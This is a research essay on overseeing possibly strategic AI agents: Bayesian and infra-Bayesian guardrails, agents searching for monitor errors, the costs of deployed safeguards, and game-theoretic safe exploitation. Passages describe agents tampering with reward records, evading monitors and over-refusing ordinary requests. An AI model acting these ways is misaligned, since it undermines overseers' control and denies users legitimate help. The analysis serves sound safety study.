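The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need α to be below about 0.00005, where the guardrail lets the agent do almost nothing. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, and its overestimates were mostly for safer arms.

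Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the proof does not limit how much useful work this prevents. They suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

Both designs may help prevent tampering. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. They fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so evidence can't favour the right one before then. If α is small enough to keep both theories, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the right theory counts tampering as harm. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would avoid seizing control of its own reward for a similar reason. It would keep a model in which its reward depends on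 whether its operators are satisfied, and under that model seizing control would bring little reward.

Scientist AI, a later design described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, goes back to a single probability. They would train a predictor to approximate the posterior average. A guardrail would withhold any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable answers could still add up to an unacceptable risk. For instance, if each raised the odds by 1%, a hundred would multiply the odds by 2.7.

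### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The designs described so far need a theory that assigns a probability to everything relevant. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its lower expectation, which is the expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set.

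An infra-Bayesian agent can also have ordinary uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance that a plan succeeds between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, it averages their worst cases and values the plan at 0.4. If it has no basis for weighting them, it merges the two ranges and values the plan at the lowest point, 0.2. An overseer could average over uncertainty it can measure, such as how often an agent makes mistakes, and use the overall worst case for uncertainty it can't measure, such as what a strategic agent wants.

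The update rule is the most unusual part. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give it in a form that a computer can run. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution *μ*, a scale *λ* and an offset *b*, and it values a plan with reward *f* at

*λ* × (expected value of *f* under *μ*) + *b*.

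At the start, *λ* is 1 and *b* is 0. When the agent learns that some possibilities did not happen, it removes them from *μ* and adds to *b* the reward that the plan would have earned in them, multiplied by their probability. It then rescales all the members together, which doesn't change how plans rank.

Suppose again that you compare bet III (red or yellow) with bet IV (black or yellow) in Ellsberg's urn, and then hear that the ball is not yellow. Both bets would have paid $100 on yellow, so each gets an offset of $100 × (2/3 − *x*), where *x* is the unknown share of black balls. Bet IV is worth $100 × *x* plus the offset, which comes to $67 whatever *x* is. Bet III is worth $33 plus the offset, but the offset is zero if *x* is 2/3, so its worst-case value is $33. You still prefer bet IV, so the update avoids the dynamic inconsistency that comes from updating every prior separately.

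This gives the same choices as making a whole plan in advance, and it has the same drawback that your choice depends on what you would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though you know it isn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about choices that depend on money already spent applies too.

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed bandit. The first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chose new probabilities within these ranges at every step. The agent always picked the second arm because its worst case was 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It would have kept picking the second arm even if the first had paid out more often over a long period.

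The agent is right not to learn if something can change the probabilities at will, because past results then don't predict the next step, and an adversary could make the first arm look good until the agent switched to it. But if the probabilities are fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the same policy loses an average of 0.3 per step forever. Whether the policy is right depends entirely on how the probabilities are set, which the agent has no way of checking.

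The comparison with Bayesian agents is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret was 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent that always chose the first arm. But that Bayesian agent started out certain of one pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that thought all the allowed pairs equally likely would also choose the second arm. In another of their tests, the infra-Bayesian agent does learn by using ordinary probabilities for part of the problem, but its caution reduces its reward in worlds that are mostly safe.

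An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also depend on the agent's policy, which is useful when others try to predict what the agent will do. In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. When the predictor is more than 55% accurate, the best policy is to take only the closed box, and their agent does so. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested the method but not the agent's ability to learn.

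Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an agent that must learn which partial hypothesis on its list is true. An adversary picks the true hypothesis. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and the adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows for that arm. Kosoy and Pathak compare the agent's reward with the reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

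They found an efficient algorithm for one case, in which the unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating arms to average outcomes. Its total regret after *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely to exist. This is an advance on a design that nobody can run, but the tractable case is far from overseeing an AI agent.

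Their simplest algorithm also tries an arm to find out more when its current estimates allow no outcome at all for that arm. Cohen and Hutter's agent would tend to leave such an unfamiliar action to its mentor. Trying the arm is sensible when one round can lose only a limited amount, but it would be reckless if an arm could cause a catastrophe.

### If the truth is not on the list

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the list of theories contains the truth, or at least a set that contains it. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a simple example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose you toss a fair coin, but your only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, you would be about 98% sure of the first theory, and after 45 heads you would be about 98% sure of the second. With more tosses, you would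 keep swinging between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

If an overseer's theories cover aligned and error-prone agents but not strategic ones, the overseer could miss the danger even when it acts on the most cautious theory. Lowering α doesn't help, because it only makes the overseer consider more of the theories already on its list.

Cohen and Hutter respond by making the list of world-models huge. One list they consider contains every world-model that a computer program can approximate in a certain technical sense, and it would be surprising if the true one were not on it. The 2026 Bengio paper similarly requires at least one of its causal models to be correct, and defends this by noting that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. These replies are convincing if computation is unlimited. A practical system would have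 to use a much smaller list or search a large one imperfectly, so it might leave out the true model or never find it.

The problem is worse when the overseer has to predict another intelligent agent. In Bengio and colleagues' 2024 framework, a theory has to describe both how the world responds and how the agent that produces the data behaves. If that agent is strategic, the true theory includes its strategy, which may be as complicated as the overseer's own.

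Kosoy and Pathak discuss a version of this called the grain of truth problem. Two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each wants a strategy that does well against everything on its list. But the strategy one player chooses may not be on the other's list, in which case the other player faces a strategy it never considered.

Infra-Bayesianism requires weaker assumptions, because a hypothesis can be true without specifying the opponent's strategy. An overseer might know only that an agent can't read certain files, and this could support a guarantee that holds whatever the agent does with the files it can read. But the stated limits still have to be right. If the second arm in the two-armed test could give a reward only 20% of the time, the guarantee of 0.4 would fail and the agent would keep choosing the worse arm. Setting the limits wide enough to be safe brings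 back the drawbacks of minimax.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that optimising against the risks a model includes can increase the risks it leaves out. Its example is the American mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders relied on models in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and they took on more of those loans because the models made them look safe. Something similar could happen to an overseer that relaxes its other checks because a guardrail comes with a proof.

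Lehman and colleagues recommend learning from evolution, which produces many different organisms, some of which survive unexpected events while others die out. This makes sense as advice to avoid relying on one kind of defence, but it is a much less attractive way to test safeguards against catastrophe, because evolution reveals fragile designs through their failure.

### If the agent looks for the estimator's mistakes

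A guardrail that is almost always right may still be unsafe if the agent can search for the cases where it is wrong. In theory, Bengio and colleagues' harm bound deals with this because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every possible action at every step, so no search could find an action more dangerous than the bound allows. But this assumes that the bound is calculated exactly and that the list of theories includes a true one. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and Bengio and colleagues say that ensuring the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in it is an open problem.

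How much a search can achieve depends on the guardrail's largest errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple result for an estimate that is never off by more than a fixed amount, say 0.01, for any policy the agent could choose. If the agent picks the policy with the best estimate, that policy is at most 0.02 worse than the best policy, because the estimate can make the chosen policy look at most 0.01 better than it is and the best policy look at most 0.01 worse. A small error on the cases that people happened to test does not guarantee this, because optimisation may lead to policies for which the error is much larger.

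Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single harmful action at random will almost certainly be blocked. If it can search through 10,000 different ones, and the guardrail's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the guardrail would miss at least one. The overseer has a good chance of noticing thousands of rejections if the agent has to submit each action, so the risk is much greater when the agent can search unobserved.

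The distribution of errors matters too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that when someone optimises an imperfect measure of a goal, the highest scores still mostly go to good options if extreme errors are rarer than extreme real successes. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores are mostly the result of error, and further optimisation can make the real outcome worse. A team that knows only its guardrail's average error can't tell which case applies.

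This can be a problem even when the agent has no hostile aims. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate many outputs, remove those that a learned safety filter rejects, and choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If the filter wrongly accepts an unsafe output, the system will choose it whenever its estimated reward is the highest of those left. In the exploding bandit, where the arms with the highest rewards were the most dangerous, an agent that only maximized reward would have a reason to choose the arms that the guardrail had wrongly allowed. But the agent in that experiment used the same beliefs as the guardrail and didn't look for the guardrail's mistakes, so the results don't show how well the bound would work against an agent that did.

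Using the worst of several estimates should make the search harder, because a harmful action then has to look safe under all of them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a practical version of this idea to training language models, basing the training target on the lowest reward from a small group of learned models. If five estimators each missed 1% of harmful actions independently, only one harmful action in ten billion would get past all five, but if they all made the same mistakes, one in a hundred still would.

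*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious groups of this kind can substantially reduce the damage from optimising too hard, but that they don't remove errors that every member shares. Training the members from different random starting points, or even using different models, doesn't guarantee that they will differ on the cases a search finds. Measuring the shared errors requires evidence from outside the group, because the members agree on those cases and comparing them won't reveal the errors.

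For the 2026 Scientist AI design, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many occasions in a coordinated way, and that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. They illustrate this with 10,000 safety judgements, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous error. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 10,000 judgements wrong would be one in 10^20,000. They stress that their theorem does not assume independence.

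That is a good argument about accidents in training, but an agent that searches for the predictor's errors can coordinate them itself by choosing the questions on which the predictor is wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions outside the scope of their result. An overseer using such a predictor against a strategic agent would have to measure the predictor's errors on the questions a determined search finds, where they could be far more common than on ordinary questions.

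## The costs of too much and too little caution

In a simple choice between two levels of caution, an overseer can work out exactly how likely a threat must be to justify the extra caution.

Leave error-prone agents out of the review example for now, so that the agent is either aligned or strategic. Moving from light to targeted review loses 5 units if the agent is aligned and saves 60 if it is strategic. More generally, let *c* be what a precaution loses when nothing is wrong, *b* what it saves when the threat is real, and *p* the probability of the threat. The precaution lowers the expected loss if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

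*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The break-even point for targeted review is 5/65, or 7.7%. Moving from targeted to full review loses another 20 units with an aligned agent and saves only 10 more with a strategic one, so the break-even point for that step is 20/30, or 66.7%. Both break-even points were slightly lower, at 5.4% and about 66%, when some agents were error-prone, because review also catches mistakes.

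Both points fall when the possible losses are larger. If every loss in the "strategic" column were ten times as large, targeted review would be worthwhile above a 0.8% chance of a strategic agent, and full review above 16.7%. If only the damage grew tenfold, and the review itself still lost 5 or 25 units, the point for full review would be 6.7%. Two people who both put the chance of a strategic agent at 10% can therefore disagree about full review because they disagree about how much damage it could do.

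The size of the damage also determines which kind of wrong estimate is worse. Suppose one overseer believes the chance is 10% when it is really 0.5%, and another believes it is 0.5% when it is really 10%. In each case below, the first chooses targeted review and the second chooses light review. The figures are the expected losses that each could have avoided with the right estimate:

| | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
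|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| "Strategic" column multiplied by ten | 2.0 | 55.5 |

With the original losses, an overseer that worries too much loses more than one that worries too little. Erring on the side of caution is better only in the second row.

### Experiments with pessimistic agents

Aryal and colleagues ran an experiment that measures the losses from too much and too little caution. Their "trap bandit" has two arms. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that occasionally loses 1,000 units. In a safe world, there is no trap. The results are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. If those figures are right, each pull of the trap loses an average of 9.6 units compared with the other arm, while each pull of the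 worse arm in a safe world loses an average of 0.4 units compared with the better one.

The infra-Bayesian agent judges each arm by its worst case, and it did not use a probability that the world was risky. The Bayesian agents started with such a probability, either correct or badly wrong, and always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
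|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the cautious agent did far better than the Bayesian with the wrong prior but no better than the one with the right prior. A different exploration method hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior. When it acted on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, it still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

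In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent had a median regret of 39.6, which means it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because the better arm is the one that might be a trap. It collected about 30 units per run when it could have collected about 70.

These medians give a rough break-even point between the cautious agent and the Bayesian that thinks the world is almost certainly safe. Caution saves 609.6 − 9.6 = 600 units in a risky world and loses 39.6 − 0.4 = 39.2 in a safe one, so it is better if the chance of a risky world is above 39.2/(600 + 39.2), or about 6%.

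The figure is rough because it uses medians where the formula requires averages, and the two can be far apart when a few runs go very badly. For the cautious agent in mostly risky worlds, the 95th percentile of regret was 15 times the median. Its average regret there must have been higher than 9.6, but even an average of 50 would move the break-even point only to about 6.5%. The figure is also rough because each group of worlds contained about 1% of the other kind.

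The experiment's 65% figure is weaker support for worst-case reasoning than it appears. Once an agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, choosing the other one loses 0.4 units per pull in a safe world and saves 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent would therefore avoid the higher-reward arm if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. Even a prior of 5%, which would have been far too low when 99% of worlds were risky, would have made the agent cautious.

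Pessimism can also stop an agent from doing its job. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes Gaskett's 2003 test of a learning method that can only lower its estimate of an action's value. The agent had to reach a goal near a cliff, and its moves had partly random results. Gaskett found that the method's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. This can happen because one unlucky slip permanently lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value, however rare such slips are.

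Gaskett also tried a compromise, in which the agent values each step by a weighted mix of the best and worst actions it could take next. With equal weights, this agent was about as pessimistic as the first but, unlike the first, sometimes reached the goal. Bengio and colleagues' most cautious guardrails had a similar problem in the exploding bandit.

Caution can also sacrifice very little. The same survey reproduces an example in which one policy earns 311 units on average but only 44 at worst, while another always earns 310. A worst-case rule selects the second policy, giving up one unit on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 266. An overseer should look for precautions like this before arguing about probabilities, because almost any probability will justify them when *c* is this small.

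### What safeguards cost in deployed systems

Developers of real AI systems can't calculate regret, but they publish some figures on the drawbacks of their safeguards. Most of these figures are for safeguards against people who misuse a model, so they are an imperfect guide to the drawbacks of supervising a model that may itself be misaligned.

The best-measured safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. In tests for Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of attempts to get past its model Claude's safeguards succeeded without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. This first version, from 2025, raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added about 23% to the computing needed.

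A year later both figures were much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing. The new system also held up well in more than 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to defeat it. A safeguard can therefore be made to refuse fewer ordinary requests and use less computing without necessarily becoming weaker.

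Safeguards that use up little of a system's value are worth having even against very unlikely disasters. Suppose a classifier uses up 1% of the value a system produces in a year, and would prevent 95% of the loss from a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 years of that value. It breaks even if the chance of the disaster is about 1 in 95,000 per year. If it used up 10% of the value, it would break even at about 1 in 9,500. The 95% figure is roughly the reduction in Anthropic's test, and is probably too high because a determined attacker can keep trying.

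An average over all traffic can also hide large losses for a few users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. An update two months later reduced these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Virologists therefore lose nearly all the benefit of the better model, even though the safeguards don't affect people who want help with a spreadsheet.

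Biologists lost a lot from the broad block compared with an unrestricted release of Fable 5. But Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone until the classifiers improved, which it thought would have taken weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the block left biologists roughly where they would have been and gave everyone else the model sooner.

Caution about cybersecurity briefly left all users without access to Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It then added a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding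 and debugging.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, nearly three weeks of lost access and the extra false alarms brought little protection. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could check it.

A later release allows a more direct measurement because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Those on Mythos are more permissive, and only vetted users can access it. Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, which had intervened on some of the tasks even though none was about cybersecurity.

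So the safeguards reduced the score by about 8% on work they were not meant to affect. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards and reports that the newer ones block about 60% fewer harmless requests. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

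Checking who the user is can reduce these harms, because it lowers *p* for the people the safeguards hinder most. By November 2026, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Applying adds paperwork, and a researcher without an organisation may be unable to apply.

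Safeguards also take people away from other work. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. An overseer also needs reviewers' time, and how much depends mainly on how often the safeguards raise false alarms.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that one in every 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless actions. The monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly, but it raises about 1,100 false alarms for every harmful action it flags.

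If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, they spend about 185 hours on false alarms for each harmful action caught, which is more than a month of full-time work. That would be well worth the time to stop a leak of a company's most valuable secrets, but absurd to stop the deletion of a temporary file.

Better detection barely changes this, because even a monitor that caught every harmful action would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more. At 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, there would be about 56 false alarms for each true one, and checking them would take about nine hours.

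Anthropic's system reaches that rate in two stages. According to UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a first check that uses very little compute flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a larger classifier examines only those. In the example, the first check alone would flag 550,000 of 10 million actions, far too many for people to read. A second automated check makes the first one usable, provided the second doesn't discard too many true alarms.

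The calculation depends heavily on the invented rate of one harmful action in 100,000, and real rates are hard to establish. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the people involved meant any harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. If only one action in 10 million were harmful, even a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 5,600 false alarms for each true alarm.

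The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches the same share of harmful actions regardless of who takes them. If a strategic agent looked for the monitor's mistakes, the overseer could do the same amount of checking and catch a much smaller share.

### Side effects of caution

A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may start dismissing alarms without reading them. If reviewers dismissed half of the true alarms, the effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%. For AI oversight, this loss of attention is a plausible conjecture. An overseer could test it by planting known harmful actions among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers catch.

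A little evidence suggests that strict safeguards can push users towards less guarded systems. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a soap-like substance that laboratories use to break open human cells when looking for infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered, and one of the two best answers cost five cents. Quick, an expert on the subject, gave the best of these answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

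This was a single question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. It shows that switching can be easy and cheap, but gives little evidence of how many people switch. Constantinides and Quick do advise researchers to find a backup model if they work in fields that Anthropic's classifiers treat as risky.

Someone with harmful aims can switch to another model as easily as anyone else, so a safeguard prevents much less harm if other models give the same help. It prevents more if the guarded model can do things that the others can't. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that are not available elsewhere. If that is right, blocking those requests protects people, but refusing a question that another model would answer for five cents mostly inconveniences the person asking.

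A safeguard can also send requests to a weaker model within the same product. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against attacks, paddo reports, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to less capable models. Every successful attack came through one of those models, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the system. That may be too strong, because the safeguards diverted the requests that looked most dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A plain refusal would have avoided that problem, at the price of giving more harmless users no answer at all.

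## Using what has been observed without becoming exploitable

Much of the effort of cautious oversight goes into checking agents that would have behaved well anyway, so an overseer has reason to relax its checks once an agent has a good record. But if the record is misleading, relaxed checks leave the overseer vulnerable. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in poker and rock-paper-scissors, where a player wants to exploit an opponent's habits without becoming exploitable.

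### What a player risks by adapting

The value of a two-player zero-sum game, *v*, is the average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy *σ* is how far its worst case falls short of that value:

ex(*σ*) = *v* − min over *τ* of *u*(*σ*, *τ*),

where *u*(*σ*, *τ*) is the player's average result from *σ* when the opponent plays *τ*. A maximin strategy has an exploitability of zero.

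In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. The only way to guarantee an average score of at least 0 is to play each move at random a third of the time, which is also the game's equilibrium. But a player who does this averages 0 against every opponent, including one who always plays rock.

Suppose your opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half its rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If you play paper with probability *q* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, you gain an average of 0.25*q* points a round. An opponent who switches to scissors can win an average of *q* points a round from you, so you risk four points for every point you gain.

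You can do better by taking the extra weight on paper only from scissors, your worst move against this opponent:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second row is the simple mixture with *q* = 1/3. Never playing scissors doubles the gain while leaving exploitability the same, because you still play rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors.

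The review example has a similar trade-off. Full review has the smallest worst-case loss, so its exploitability is 0, compared with 10 for targeted review and 70 for light review. Under the original prior, moving from full to light review saves 22.3 units on average. Moving only to targeted review saves 19.5, which is 87% of that saving with a seventh of the exploitability.

### Trusting a prediction part of the time

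Someone who has watched an opponent can estimate how often it makes each move and play the best response to that estimate, but this response can lose heavily to other opponents. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) showed this in a two-player version of Texas Hold'em poker. It measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and on this scale a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost 701 to another weak program and 620 to a program that played close to equilibrium.

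Johanson and colleagues' alternative is the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability *p* and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. The player then picks the strategy *σ* that maximises

*p* × *u*(*σ*, prediction) + (1 − *p*) × min over *τ* of *u*(*σ*, *τ*).

This is the robust Bayesian's contamination formula with ε = 1 − *p*, written for gains instead of losses. Against the opponent who favours rock, the solution is the equilibrium if *p* is below 2/3 and pure paper if *p* is above 8/9. In between, the player uses rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. Johanson and colleagues' example, in which you expect a new version of a program to play 75% of its hands like the old one, falls in this middle range.

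A restricted Nash response provably earns the most against the predicted opponent among strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. McCracken and Bowling's earlier paper, *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed finding the best strategy that risks no more than a chosen amount, but their method was too slow for games much bigger than rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted Nash response only requires solving a slightly altered version of the game.

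For A60, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the exploitability was about 100. This strategy won 582 from A60, compared with 93 for the near-equilibrium program, and lost at most 45 to any of the other seven programs. Restricted responses were also less sensitive than best responses to small errors in the prediction. Two of the programs differed only in how long an algorithm had spent computing them. When a best response computed for one played against the other, it won 30% less than a best response computed for that opponent. For restricted responses, the difference was about 5%.

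### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the loss in each round, but the losses can add up. With an exploitability of 1/3, a player could lose 333 points over 1,000 rounds to an opponent who had worked out its strategy.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how a player can exploit an opponent's mistakes without letting their own expected payoff fall below the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm had once conjectured that this was impossible. Their method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected payoff even if the player sticks to an equilibrium strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker.

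Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against its only equilibrium strategy, which is to play each move equally often. An opponent who always plays rock is making a serious mistake, but loses nothing until you start playing more paper, which exposes you to a risk that no earlier gift has offset.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "fumble", that loses to the other three, the equilibrium strategy is still to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. If the opponent fumbles while you are playing this strategy, you gain one point more than the game's value, and you can risk that point later. For example, you can play paper for one round, because the most you can lose is 1. If the opponent plays scissors, you lose the extra point and go back to the equilibrium strategy. If it plays rock, you have 2 points to risk.

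The account records expected gains, so a lucky win doesn't count. In games with hidden cards, the player also assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible wherever its observed play doesn't show what it would have done. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) details this procedure and adapts it for players who have only an approximate equilibrium, replacing the game's value with the worst-case result of the player's existing strategy.

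This lower standard creates gifts where there were none. Suppose your usual strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays paper 2 percentage points too often and scissors 2 points too rarely. At worst it loses an average of 0.02 a round, but it gains an average of 0.04 when the opponent plays rock, so each rock adds the difference, 0.06, to the account. The guarantee is also weaker, because you could now lose an average of 0.02 a round forever.

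### Staking a fixed amount

Even in a game without gifts, a player can exploit an opponent if it accepts a small total loss, however long the match lasts. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Best of Both Worlds* for a method based on an earlier algorithm called phased aggression. The player's expected result is at most 1 unit worse than the safe strategy's, where a unit is the gap between the best and worst results of a single round. Over a long enough match, the player also gains steadily from an opponent who keeps making exploitable mistakes.

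The player runs a learning algorithm alongside the safe strategy. The learner can fall at most *R* units behind the best fixed strategy, where *R* grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The match then goes as follows:

1. The player follows the learner with a probability of only 1/*R* and the safe strategy otherwise. It can therefore fall at most 1 unit behind the safe strategy.
2. This phase ends when the results suggest that some fixed strategy would have beaten the safe one by more than 2*R*. The learner is at most *R* behind that strategy, so it must be at least *R* ahead of the safe one. The player, who followed it with probability 1/*R*, is at least 1 unit ahead.
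3. The player doubles the probability of following the learner and restarts it. It can now lose at most 2 units, and will have gained at least 2 if the phase ends. In later phases these figures are 4, 8 and so on, until the player follows the learner all the time.

After three completed phases, for example, the player is at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units ahead and can lose at most 8 in the fourth.

If the player sees only the result of the move it made, and not what its other moves would have earned, the proof requires the safe strategy to play every move with at least some minimum probability. The player can then try every move at no extra risk by following the safe strategy. If that strategy always made the same move, the player could learn about the others only by departing from it, and each departure might lose something. In many games, the safe strategy leaves some moves out. The player can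 still apply the method to the moves the safe strategy uses, which keeps the loss bounded but gives up any gains that depend on the other moves.

This result is consistent with the claim that rock-paper-scissors offers nothing to a safe player, because Ganzfried and Sandholm allow no expected loss, while Müller and colleagues allow a loss of one unit. That allowance covers the risk of the first departures from equilibrium, and winnings cover the risk of later ones. Phased aggression relies on an equilibrium strategy that uses every move. In a symmetric game like this one, the same condition rules out gifts, because every move breaks even against such a strategy.

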